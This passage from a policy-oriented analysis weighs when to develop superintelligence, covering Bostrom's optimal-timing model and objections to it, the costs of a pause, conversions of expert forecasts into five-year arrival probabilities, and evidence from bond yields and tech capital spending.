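which is true for any x below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be one-third.

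The next model allows people to wait while safety research reduces the risk. Each year of waiting costs about 2.5% of them their lives. Bostrom's formula puts the best moment to launch at the point where the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is today's death rate (1/40 a year), m₁ is the death rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r is the continuous rate at which research reduces the risk. If the initial risk is 50%, the formula gives these results.

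| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.0% |

Long delays are justified only when research moves at an intermediate speed. If it is very slow, waiting achieves too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime, and if it is fast, a short wait is enough.

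Bostrom also finds that giving less weight to distant years usually favours a later launch, while a large improvement in the quality of life favours an earlier one. He expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the finished system, so in many of his scenarios it is best to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deployment. He says the analysis does not, on its own, support any particular policy.

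In the second row of the table, it is best to launch at a 19% risk of killing everyone. This result is possible because the model counts only the remaining years of people now alive as the loss from extinction. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that many people, himself included, also care about future generations. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI apocalypse for the prospect of living to 1,000. He also notes that Bostrom never mentions consent, and thinks that at least a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone launches. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites polling in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The question did not include the prospect of living 1,400 years, so it tests Haggstrom's claim only indirectly.

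Readers on the forum LessWrong raised similar objections to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. One said that in Bostrom's version of the surgery, a utilitarian planner schedules the operation without asking what the patient wants. Another pointed out that some outcomes are worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI. A third asked why medical progress without superintelligence appeared only as a side calculation. Bostrom replied that he was working out what one moral view implies without endorsing it as the whole truth. He agreed that advances in longevity medicine would make a longer delay optimal.

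These objections are good reasons not to treat 97% as an acceptable risk, but they don't make delay harmless. Someone who cares about future generations still has to count the people who die during a pause, though a small reduction in the risk of extinction could outweigh those deaths.

Delaying superintelligence can also leave people exposed to other dangers for longer. McAleese (2022) points out in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that superintelligence might protect people from engineered diseases and other new technologies. He concludes that delay tends to reduce the total risk if the risk from AI is high relative to all other risks combined, and to increase it if the risk from AI is relatively low.

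### Pausing when transformative AI is near

The lives lost to delay count against a pause mainly if transformative AI is near. If it is decades away, a pause this year withholds ordinary AI products but no cure for ageing. If it would otherwise arrive next year, every month of delay could postpone such a cure. At 170,000 deaths a day, the upper limit for a year's delay is 62 million lives lost. The actual number would be lower because new treatments need trials and factories and would not save everyone at once.

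The example with three options assumed that a pause costs the same $400 billion whether or not arrival is real. Let B be the additional benefits, in billions of dollars, that people would lose during the pause if arrival was real. G falls from 600 to 600 − B, and the break-even probability becomes

400 / (1,000 − B)

If B is 300, the pause breaks even at a 57% chance of arrival rather than 40%. If B is 600 or more, the pause never has a positive expected value. Once B reaches 210, the pause is no better than preparation, even if arrival is certain.

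A higher chance of early arrival therefore strengthens the case for the emergency programme more clearly than the case for a pause. The argument for pausing also needs evidence that the extra time would make AI safer. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) sets out this condition in a model of a laboratory that pauses and then resumes the same path. The pause adds exposure to danger from the systems the laboratory already has. If that danger starts at w a month, and research reduces it at a rate of m a month, a pause of δ months adds

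w × (1 − e^(−mδ)) / m

If the risk starts at 0.1% a month and research cuts it by 5% a month, a year's pause adds about 0.9 percentage points of risk. The pause reduces overall risk only if the same research also lowers later risks by more than that. If the research achieves nothing, the pause adds 1.2 points and later risks stay the same.

Bostrom warns that if a pause in AI development comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. Chip production and research on algorithms might also continue during a pause, which could make AI advance explosively once the pause ends.

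The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank quoted in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argued that a unilateral moratorium would give China an enormous advantage. It cited the head of Alibaba, who had announced a plan to pursue superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion. If such rivals continued, the country that paused would lose the benefits of its own AI but still face much of the danger from theirs.

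## From conflicting forecasts to a range of probabilities

The 10% and 2% from the ministers' two advisers are hypothetical figures. Real forecasters seldom publish a probability for the next five years. They give a median year, or the chance of some event before a date they choose, and the events differ between forecasters. Ministers who want a figure for the five years to the end of 2031 have to derive it themselves.

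### The latest forecasts

The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote *AI 2027*. In November 2026, its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. The term means AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The update also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

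Three months earlier the same people sounded much calmer, and Kokotajlo had just lowered his chance of such AI by the end of 2027 from 25% to 23%, according to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project blog. A report from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, did the most to change their minds. METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Even the most aggressive version of the group's forecasting model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would cause that much acceleration by November. Lifland and colleagues published in a hurry and warned that their modelling might contain errors, though they doubted that any would overturn the main conclusions.

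Other forecasters expect a longer wait. Ord's own distribution, in the Forethought essay of March 2026, has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval of three to a hundred years. On Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit a forecast, the median date for the "first general AI system" was October 2032 in late July 2026.

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, along with superforecasters, who are people with outstanding records at predicting geopolitical events. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from spring 2026, the median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happened, the median expert's middle date for it was 2050, and the median superforecaster's was 2047. The institute sets a high bar for AGI, which must outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical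 occupation.

The median forecasts of 2047 for machines that outperform humans and 2116 for full automation come from a 2023 survey of thousands of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts. Sarma and colleagues still regarded it as the latest large survey in early 2026.

### Turning a date into a five-year probability

The expert panel's figures need two steps. The 2050 median applies only if AGI comes before 2100, so the chance of AGI by 2050 is

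0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40

An official who saw only "median 2050" would probably assume 50%. Even the 40% is approximate, because the median expert may not be the same person on both questions.

Ministers then need an assumption about how this 40% is spread over the 24 years from the end of 2026 to the end of 2050. If it is spread evenly, about 8% falls in the first five years. If the yearly probability starts at zero and climbs steadily, the first five years get less than 2%. If it starts high and falls steadily to zero, they get 15%. A simple compromise is to assume that AGI has the same chance of arriving in every year that it has not already arrived. A forecaster who gives a probability q of arrival within m years is then committed to a five-year probability of

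1 − (1 − q)^(5/m)

With q at 0.40 and m at 24, the result is 10%.

We can check this shortcut against Ord's forecast, because he gives both a median and a five-year probability. His median is 12 years away, which the formula converts to a five-year probability of 25%. His own figure is about 20%. The formula's figure is higher because he thinks arrival in the next year or two is less likely than arrival a little later. This error is acceptable because the forecasts themselves differ by a factor of ten.

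Kokotajlo published his early-2026 distribution in enough detail that the shortcut isn't needed. Ord divides it by American presidential terms, with a 28% chance of arrival in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. Kokotajlo therefore gave a 63% chance of arrival by January 2033. The five years from March 2026 end a little over halfway through the next term, so if the 35% is spread evenly across that term, the chance of arrival within five years is 28% plus about 19%, or about 47%. His median of 2030 implies a slightly higher chance, about half.

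On a distribution like Kokotajlo's, if one term passes without such AI, the probability that it arrives in the next term should rise. Suppose January 2029 comes without it and he has learned nothing else. He would have to rescale the remaining 72% to 100%, which would raise the next term's share from 35% to 35/72, or 49%. In practice he would also have learned something about his model, which might lower that figure.

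The table uses the shortcut for Metaculus, the expert panel and the 2023 survey.

| Forecast | Event | Chance within five years |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures authors, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks, if nobody slows development | at least 35% to 65% |
| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | about 50% |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | first general AI system | 43% |
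| Ord, March 2026 | AI that could take over and is doubling the rate of progress | 20% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | machines that outperform humans at every task | 13% |
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | AGI, as most of the panel would recognise it | 10% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | full automation of labour | 4% |

### Why the forecasts differ

The two rows for the 2023 survey cover the same profession in the same year, but the medians behind them are 69 years apart. Sarma and colleagues explain that full automation requires businesses to adopt the machines as well as engineers to build them, but businesses would probably not wait 69 years to adopt machines that are better and cheaper. Asking about the same event in different ways also shifted the estimates by ten to 15 years. Many respondents probably had no settled view of the date and came up with one when asked. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys,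 the median moved by 13 years for machines that outperform humans and by 48 years for full automation.

Forecasters also make different assumptions. Until August 2026, the AI Futures forecasters had not made clear whether their dates allowed for governments slowing AI down, and some of them had assumed no slowdown. They now forecast what would happen if AI were developed as fast as is technically feasible. The example with three options makes the same assumption, so these forecasts suit it. They suit the $1 billion emergency programme less well, because that programme is useful only if transformative AI actually arrives. For that decision, ministers should lower the AI Futures figures to allow for a slowdown.

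The Forecasting Research Institute found wide disagreement about when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median date was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public. These medians span nine years even though the skill is measurable and AI companies are working hard to improve it.

People who know the technology well are no closer to one another. In early 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thought AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely come in 2026 or 2027. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, has a median of 2045 for the automation of all remote work. Amodei has inside knowledge, but he also raises money on the strength of such predictions. (Investors who supply the money are making an implicit forecast of their own.)

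### How shorter-range forecasts have turned out

Nobody can score a forecast of transformative AI until it arrives or the forecast date passes, but some predictions about the stages before it can now be checked. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were mostly slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months. Todd, who had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, found that his own forecasts for the end of 2026 had been too cautious.

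This is a good reason to raise the lower estimates somewhat, but a weaker reason to adopt the company leaders' dates for transformative AI. All of these forecasts covered the same technology over the same 18 months, so one burst of fast progress could have made every optimist look right. The groups' biases may also be unstable, since the superforecasters were more optimistic than the experts on the question about eight-hour tasks.

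AI Futures has compared its scenario, *AI 2027*, with events so far. In August 2026 it judged that reality was moving at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. Its worst miss was on how much public attention AI would get, and the Chinese government had not merged the country's AI projects as the scenario described. By November it thought that, on the METR estimate, AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario. The two assessments use different measures and point in opposite directions, so the group doesn't yet have a clear forecasting record.

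Their forecasts have also moved in both directions. During 2025, Lifland moved his median for AGI from 2031 to 2035. In the first three months of 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). An automated coder is AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers. Honest forecasters should revise often when evidence arrives quickly, but a minister who had adopted their latest median each time would have changed plans repeatedly, in opposite directions, in under two years.

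Ramez Naam thinks forecasters have been measuring the wrong thing. Many forecasts extend the trend in METR's best-known chart, which tracks the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they would take a person. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares such forecasts with data from inside OpenAI and Google, where the work is messier than benchmark tasks. From June to October, the length of the research tasks that OpenAI's systems could handle at 80% reliability grew far more slowly than the chart or *AI 2027* would imply. Naam used little or no Anthropic data because the company hadn't published enough detail, while METR's estimate of a doubled pace covers only Anthropic, so both findings could be correct. Naam's finding matters to the ministers because accurate forecasts of benchmark results can still be wrong about when AI will change the world.

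Good forecasters have proved their skill mainly over short periods. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, which found that superforecasters judged events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days away. Five years is about six times as long as 300 days. Ministers can learn from the record that recent forecasts tended to predict events too late, but not whose five-year probability to use.

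### Ord's case for a broad distribution

Ord thinks that people should respond to lasting disagreement among experts with a broad distribution that gives real weight to both early and late dates, rather than choose one forecast. Someone with a narrow range of dates must believe that equally smart and well-informed people are very unlikely to be seeing the matter more clearly, when that "actually happens half the time". The experts also come from different fields, and nobody is in a good position to judge all of their evidence and rules of thumb.

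He adds that the experts are less certain than their reputations suggest. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Erdil and the forecaster Ajeya Cotra each drew a curve for when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. The medians were far apart, but the curves had the same lopsided shape and overlapped a great deal. Ord thinks averaging the three would be a reasonable approach. Since then, Kokotajlo has moved his curve later and Erdil has moved his earlier. In a set of leading estimates that Epoch AI collected in 2023, every 80% interval was at least 50 years wide.

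One possible weakness is the assumption that the experts are epistemic peers, people equally likely to be right. Ord's "half the time" holds only between two equals. Todd's results suggest that some groups have recently been better than others, and a minister may reasonably trust a specialist more than a physicist who has never used the latest systems. This is an argument for unequal weights, though, and the decision to prepare hardly depends on the weights. Suppose a minister gives a weight w to a forecaster who says 50% and the rest to one who says 2%. The combined probability is

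0.50 × w + 0.02 × (1 − w)

which passes the 2.5% break-even once w is a little over 1%. To reject preparation, the minister would have to be about 99% sure that the more sceptical forecaster is the one to follow, and nothing in the record of AI forecasting justifies that much confidence. The same arithmetic makes it easy for a single extreme forecast to dominate an average, so a forecaster should have to show a method and some record before getting any weight at all.

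Ord's argument is more vulnerable in assuming that forecasters err independently. Ten forecasters who make unrelated mistakes are far more reliable together than any one of them, but AI forecasters share data, methods and friends. Kokotajlo set one of the main inputs to his August forecast partly by deferring to Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt. He was also reassured that three ways of predicting when the automated coder would arrive gave nearly the same date. But the authors had chosen the inputs for all three, and acknowledged that they might have unconsciously favoured their existing views. In November, the whole group changed its forecasts in response to one METR report.

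Statisticians can express the effect in a formula. If n forecasters each have errors with variance σ², and any two of them have errors with correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If ten forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.6, a number chosen for illustration, averaging their forecasts reduces the variance only to 0.64σ², about what one and a half independent forecasters would achieve. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that they are right, and the true date could easily lie outside the range of their forecasts. Shared errors undermine Ord's appeal to the variety of expert opinion but strengthen his conclusion, because they mean the distribution should be even wider than the visible disagreement.

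Allowing for unknown errors has to widen a forecast in both directions. In August Brendan Halstead, an AI Futures author, thought the group's model was too confident in giving a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He lowered the figures to 60% and 80% to allow for unknown errors. Three months later, the surprise was that progress had been faster than the model predicted. Forecasters often treat "unknown unknowns" only as reasons to expect delay, which shifts a distribution later instead of broadening it.

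Averaging has another cost, which is that it can hide a disagreement about how AI progress works. Suppose one model, in which AI rapidly improves AI, gives a 60% chance of arrival within five years, and another, in which shortages of computing power hold progress back, gives 4%. With equal weights the average is 32%, a figure that neither model supports. It is still the right probability for a minister who can't choose between them. But preparation may work less well in a world where AI improves that fast. If it averts $40 billion of damage under the fast model and $400 billion under the slow one, the expected saving, in billions of dollars, is

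0.5 × 0.60 × 40 + 0.5 × 0.04 × 400 = 20

An official who averaged the probabilities and the savings separately would multiply 32% by $220 billion and get expected savings of about $70 billion. The $10 billion preparation is worth buying either way, but the true return is two dollars for each dollar spent, rather than seven. Ministers should therefore multiply probability by savings within each model, then average the results.

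### A range for the next five years

A defensible range for the probability of transformative AI by the end of 2031 is 5% to 50%. These limits are a judgement, because the forecasts cover different events and the forecasters copy from one another, so no formula can combine them. The lower limit is slightly above the survey's 4% for full automation, because AI could double the rate of technological progress long before it automated every job, and because recent forecasts have mostly underestimated how fast AI would improve. The expert panel's 10% and Ord's 20% both fall within the range.

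AI Futures would put the top of the range higher. Its November forecast assumes no slowdown, depends heavily on one estimate from one company, and concerns what AI can do rather than how much the world has changed. These are good enough reasons not to centre the range on that forecast, but they don't justify ignoring it. If other companies report a similar acceleration in 2027, the top of the range should rise.

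The adviser who estimates 2% is outside the range. She could defend her figure if she meant the full automation of labour, or if she had strong evidence that current methods will stall. Without either, she is more confident than the forecasting record justifies.

The $10 billion preparation breaks even at 2.5%, which is below the whole range, so on those numbers the ministers can go ahead without settling who is right about the date. The smaller emergency programme breaks even at 5%, the bottom of the range. A pause beats preparation only above 65%, and the range doesn't go above that. But if preparation averted only a tenth as much damage as the ministers suppose, it would break even at 25%, and the Ord and Metaculus forecasts would fall on opposite sides of that figure.

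## What investors' behaviour says about arrival dates

Investors lose money if they are wrong about transformative AI, while forecasters lose some reputation, so economists have looked for signs of what investors expect. They look mainly at interest rates on long-term government bonds and at technology companies' spending on data centres. These two signs seem to conflict, because five American companies plan to spend almost five times as much in 2026 as they did in 2022, yet bond investors accept interest rates that look normal for a world in which nothing extraordinary happens.

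Neither observation gives ministers a probability by itself. It can only change the one they already hold, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

If AI companies are more likely to spend heavily when transformative AI is near, then heavy spending should raise a minister's estimate that it is near. Suppose the probability of heavy spending is 0.9 if transformative AI is near and 0.45 if it isn't. The evidence is twice as probable in the first case, so the likelihood ratio is 2. Odds are the probability that something will happen divided by the probability that it won't, so a minister who starts at 20% has prior odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Multiplying these by the likelihood ratio gives posterior odds of 0.5, which is a probability of 33%.

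The result depends heavily on that 0.45. If fear of their rivals would make companies spend almost as much even if transformative AI were far away, the probability of heavy spending in that case might be 0.8. The likelihood ratio is then 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, and the minister's estimate ends up at only 22%.

The evidence would have to be much stronger to change this minister's decisions. The emergency programme breaks even at a probability of 5%, and a pause beats preparation above 65%. Lowering the minister's probability from 20% to below 5% takes a likelihood ratio under 0.21, meaning evidence almost five times as probable if transformative AI is far away as if it is near. Raising it above 65% takes a ratio of more than 7.4.

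### Why interest rates should rise

Government bond prices can offer evidence about when investors expect transformative AI, because they depend on how much people want money in the future compared with now, and transformative AI would change that for almost everyone. The relevant figure is the real interest rate, the return after inflation. It is easy to observe in the United States because the government sells bonds, called TIPS, whose payments rise with consumer prices.

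Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, begin with a standard result in economics. One way to write it is

r = ρ + δ + γg − ½γ²σ²

- r is the real interest rate.
- ρ is impatience. Most people would rather have a dollar now than later, so lenders want compensation for waiting.
- δ is the yearly probability that everyone dies. Nobody would be left to spend the savings, so a higher δ makes people save less, and borrowers must offer more to attract money.
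- g is the expected growth of consumption, and γ is the coefficient of risk aversion, as in Growiec and Prettner's model. People who expect to be rich soon have little reason to save today, so γg raises the rate.
- σ² is the variance of that growth. Uncertainty makes people save as a precaution, so the last term lowers the rate.

With ρ at 1%, γ at 1, and no uncertainty or risk of extinction, growth of 2% a year gives a real interest rate of 3%. Growth of 30% a year, the level Chow and colleagues use to define transformative AI that goes well, gives 31%. A yearly extinction risk of 5% would add five percentage points to either figure. Both prospects raise the rate, so an observer doesn't need to know which one investors expect. Share prices are harder to interpret. AI that killed everyone would make shares worthless, and even AI that went well could lower their price, because high interest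 rates reduce what future profits are worth today.

Chow and colleagues also tested the link between growth and interest rates. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates tended to precede faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years, and surveys of professional forecasters covering 89 countries gave similar results. The evidence on extinction has to be indirect. When a new AIDS therapy raised life expectancy in Malawi, people there saved more and spent more on education. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

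In the forum post that preceded the paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out that long-term real rates were far below what the theory predicts for a world expecting transformative AI. The American 30-year real rate averaged 0.7% over 2022 and ended the year at 1.6%. Britain sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a yield of −2.4% in autumn 2021. They concluded that either transformative AI is unlikely for the next 30 to 50 years or investors are making a very large mistake. They thought investors had decisively rejected timelines of up to ten years.

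### How much a rate can reveal

The jump from 3% to 31% applies to people who are certain that growth will explode. Someone who thinks it only possible will demand a much smaller increase. Let q be the probability that a bond's payment will be almost worthless to its owner because she will be dead or extremely rich by then. This risk should reduce the price she will pay for the bond by at most a fraction q. If the bond makes a single payment after T years, its yield rises by up to −ln(1 − q)/T, which gives these figures.

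| Chance that the payment will be almost worthless | Largest rise in a 10-year yield | Largest rise in a 30-year yield |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 20% | 2.2 points | 0.7 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |

By May 2026 the American 30-year real yield had climbed to 2.7%, the figure that Wachter and Wachter (2026) use for their calculations in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*. Suppose investors shared Ord's median of 2038 and expected growth of 30% a year from then on. That could add as much as 2.3 points to the yield, so without AI it might have been as low as about 0.4%. This is plausible, since the yield averaged 0.7% in 2022. But a yield of 2.7% is also consistent with investors ignoring AI, because yields move for many other reasons, including inflation, central-bank policy and government borrowing. The 30-year real yield was below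 zero in March 2022 and rose by more than 1.6 points before the end of the year, although ChatGPT was not released until 30 November.

The argument from low interest rates was therefore stronger when Chow and colleagues made it than it is now, but it is still evidence against the most extreme view. If most bond investors at the end of 2022 had believed there was a 50% chance of explosive growth or extinction within a few years, the ten-year real rate would have been far above 1.6%.

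The theory itself also has exceptions, which Chow and colleagues acknowledge. If people care only about how their consumption compares with their neighbours', growth that lifts everyone equally doesn't reduce their wish to save. If AI keeps creating new things worth buying, an extra dollar may stay valuable however rich people become. In both cases the prospect of extinction would still raise interest rates, but the prospect of abundance would not.

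### What happens when a new model comes out

Looking at changes in yields avoids having to guess what their level would have been without AI. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025, revised July 2026) tracked US government bond yields around 30 dates on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model, from ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 to December 2025. If new models made investors expect explosive growth or extinction sooner, the simple theory predicts that yields would rise.

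Bond yields fell around AI model releases, by an average of more than ten basis points (0.1 percentage points) at some maturities, and were still lower about six weeks later. When a bond's yield falls, its price rises, so investors were paying more for the same future payment. A fall of 0.1 percentage points raises the price of a 20-year bond that makes a single payment by about 2%. The fall began 10 to 15 trading days before a release, perhaps because word had spread from outside experts with early access to some of the models.

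Andrews and Farboodi then sorted the releases by how the Metaculus forecast for general AI changed. The forecast date moved earlier around 17 releases and later around the other 13. The fall in yields was concentrated around the 17 releases where the date moved earlier. Changes around the rest were smaller and statistically indistinguishable from chance.

Thirty releases is a small sample, and inflation reports, elections and central-bank meetings also moved bonds throughout the period. To check that the pattern was not a coincidence, Andrews and Farboodi compared it with 5,000 sets of randomly chosen dates. After a correction for the number of bonds tested, the result for all 30 releases holds up over 15 trading days on either side of the release but not over 30. The result for the 17 good-news releases holds up over both periods, but only over the shorter one in a second test that makes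 weaker assumptions about release dates. The evidence is therefore stronger for the initial drop than for its persistence over six weeks.

*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) poses a more serious challenge. It adds open models, which anyone can download and modify, giving a sample of 23 open and 24 closed models. Yields fell by about ten basis points around the closed releases and rose by about ten around the open ones, so the change across all 47 was about zero. Yet forecasts of when general AI would arrive had moved in much the same way around both kinds. The paper also found no meaningful difference between releases that brought the forecast date forward and those that pushed it back, which is the distinction Andrews and Farboodi rely on. Investors may have been reacting to who would profit from a model rather than to how close it brought transformative AI, or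 the release dates may have coincided with other news.

Andrews and Farboodi have changed their interpretation of the evidence. In the 2025 version of their paper, which covered releases in 2023 and 2024, they interpreted the fall in yields as a sign of lower expected growth, a lower perceived chance of extreme outcomes, or both. That September, Marginal Revolution's post *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) reprinted the abstract under the one-word answer "No". In the 2026 version, yields also fall, but Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors do take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, because news about AI moves the prices of assets unrelated to it.

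One reason for the change is that the original interpretation requires implausibly large numbers. In the simple model, each release lowered either expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the yearly probability of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, the second figure adds up to 2.9 points, so investors would have had to start with a probability of at least 2.9% a year. That is hard to reconcile with a 30-year real rate of 1.6% at the end of 2022, because extinction risk is only one component of that rate.

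### Theories that fit either direction

Other models of how people save give very different predictions. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) assumes that AI will take over all human work and the wages will go to whoever controls the AI. Each household's share depends on how much capital, such as company shares or machinery, it owns when AI arrives, so households compete to own capital beforehand. Anyone who lends money instead of buying capital gives up a claim on future AI labour, and wants a high interest rate in return. When households' beliefs about arrival dates resemble those of well-known AI forecasters, the model's one-year interest rate rises to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without the competition.

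His next paper reaches the opposite conclusion. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), AI can raise growth from 2% to 11% while the risk-free rate falls to near zero. Andrews and Farboodi explain that AI shifts wealth towards people who own risky assets. Those who hold mainly safe bonds may miss the gains and see their wages lose value, so they save more because they expect to be poorer even as the economy booms. The effect on bond yields before AI arrives is small and negative at every maturity. The newsletter publisher Blockworks quotes Maresca as saying that the two papers "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities". If he is right, ministers can't infer much from yields until they know who will own the AI.

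Chow and colleagues thought inequality mattered less, because prices mostly reflect the wishes of people with a lot of money. Even if only a small elite expected to become very rich, they argued, its members' reluctance to save would drive rates up. Ricardo Caballero's 2026 work on speculative growth, which Andrews and Farboodi summarise, instead assumes that wealthy households save a larger share of what they gain. A boom in AI shares therefore greatly increases savings, some of which go into safe bonds and push interest rates down. Low rates in turn support high share prices and more investment in AI. In this account, yields fall on good news about AI even though people expect to consume more.

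Another explanation is the government's finances. Faster growth would raise tax revenue and make American debt safer to hold, so investors would accept a lower yield. Wachter and Wachter calculate that two extra percentage points of annual growth for 30 years would cut the debt from about 120% of GDP to about 65%, if the government otherwise taxed and spent as before. They think the lower risk of default could offset 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points of any rise in interest rates. But if this were the main cause, the price of insurance against an American default should have fallen around model releases, and Andrews and Farboodi found little systematic change.

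Even if economists agreed on the theory, well-informed investors might be unable to correct a wrong price. Chow and colleagues estimated that if bond investors were overlooking transformative AI, there was easily $1 trillion to be made in American government bonds alone. To collect it, an investor would have to bet that long-term rates will rise, put up collateral, and cover any losses until enough other investors change their minds. A fund manager who makes the right bet three years too early may lose her clients before she profits. If AI arrives suddenly, the profit comes when money is of little use or nobody is alive to spend it. These obstacles make it easier for a gap to persist between Silicon Valley's growth expectations and interest rates. Halperin was still discussing that gap in a March interview, Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative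 AI* (2026).

Bond yields are thus good evidence that most of the money in the bond market belongs to people who aren't confident of explosive growth or extinction within ten years. But we can't tell from yields whether investors put the chance at 5% or 20%. The difference would move the yield on a 30-year bond by at most 0.6 percentage points, and the theories disagree on whether it would rise or fall. Most buyers of government bonds also know little about AI research, so even a perfect measure of their beliefs would be weak evidence of the date. If ministers put the chance that transformative AI is near at 20%, and judged present yields to be 0.8 times as likely if it is near as if it is far away, their estimate would fall to 17%.

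### What the companies are spending

The money going into data centres comes from people who are well informed about AI. Sarma and colleagues, who call this evidence "the market weight signal", count capital investment among the forecasting inputs with predictive value because the investors are informed and stand to lose money. Wachter and Wachter collected capital spending figures for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, mostly from company filings.

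| Year | Capital spending, billions of dollars | As a share of American GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 155 | 0.6% |
| 2024 | 226 | 0.8% |
| 2025 | 381 | 1.2% |
| 2026 (forecast) | 755 | 2.4% |
| 2027 (estimate) | 1,090 | 3.4% |

The totals include some spending outside the United States and some unrelated to AI, such as warehouses, so the shares of GDP are approximate. Even so, the 2026 share is well above the late-1990s telecommunications boom's peak of about 1.5% of GDP. Companies have raised their plans further since Wachter and Wachter compiled the table. In July 2026, Fortune reported that Amazon would spend about $220 billion in 2026, up from $200 billion, and SiliconANGLE reported that Alphabet had raised its plan from about $180 billion to between $195 billion and $205 billion. These changes bring the 2026 total to about $795 billion.

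Wachter and Wachter ask what the companies must believe for this to make sense. A company that wants to make money adds chips and buildings until the last dollar only just pays for itself. If AI becomes more productive, the amount of equipment worth owning grows in proportion. Before the boom, the five companies spent $155 billion a year replacing equipment that lasts about four years, so they owned about $620 billion of it. From 2024 to 2027 they will have spent $2,452 billion. The productivity multiple that justifies this is

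(2,452/620 + 0.75) / 1.75 ≈ 2.7

The 0.75 is the share of the old equipment that survives the first year. The 1.75 covers the enlarged stock plus replacing a quarter of it in each of three years. Much of the total is a guess, since no company has given formal guidance for 2027, but the result isn't very sensitive to the 2027 figure. If spending that year only matched the original forecast for 2026, the multiple would be about 2.4.

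The 2.7-fold increase in productivity applies only to the AI sector, which was about 3% of the economy before the boom. By itself, it would add about 5 percentage points to GDP by 2030, or 0.8 points of growth a year. That is much more than the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI would raise productivity by about 0.7% over a decade, but far less than a doubling of the rate of technological progress.

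Wachter and Wachter get their larger numbers by adding further booms of the same size. In their model, another boom may arrive in 2029 and another in 2030, each with a 50% probability.

| Further booms | Probability | Extra GDP growth by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5 points |
| One | 50% | 20 points |
| Two | 25% | 58 points |

Wachter and Wachter assumed the 50% rather than inferring it from spending or share prices. They chose it because it represents the greatest possible uncertainty about an event that either happens or doesn't, and they cite the wide spread of published forecasts in support. At 10% a year instead of 50%, the chance of two further booms falls from 25% to 1%, and the average extra growth by 2030 falls from about 26 points to between 8 and 9. The 58-point figure therefore reflects their assumption and is not the market's forecast.

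They do derive one probability from market prices, a boom probability of about 4% a year for the years after 2030. They get it by working out how fast dividends would have to grow to justify the level of the American stock market in May 2026. The estimate is rough because it depends on an assumed return on shares and attributes the growth to AI, but it is less than a tenth of the figure they assume for 2029 and 2030.

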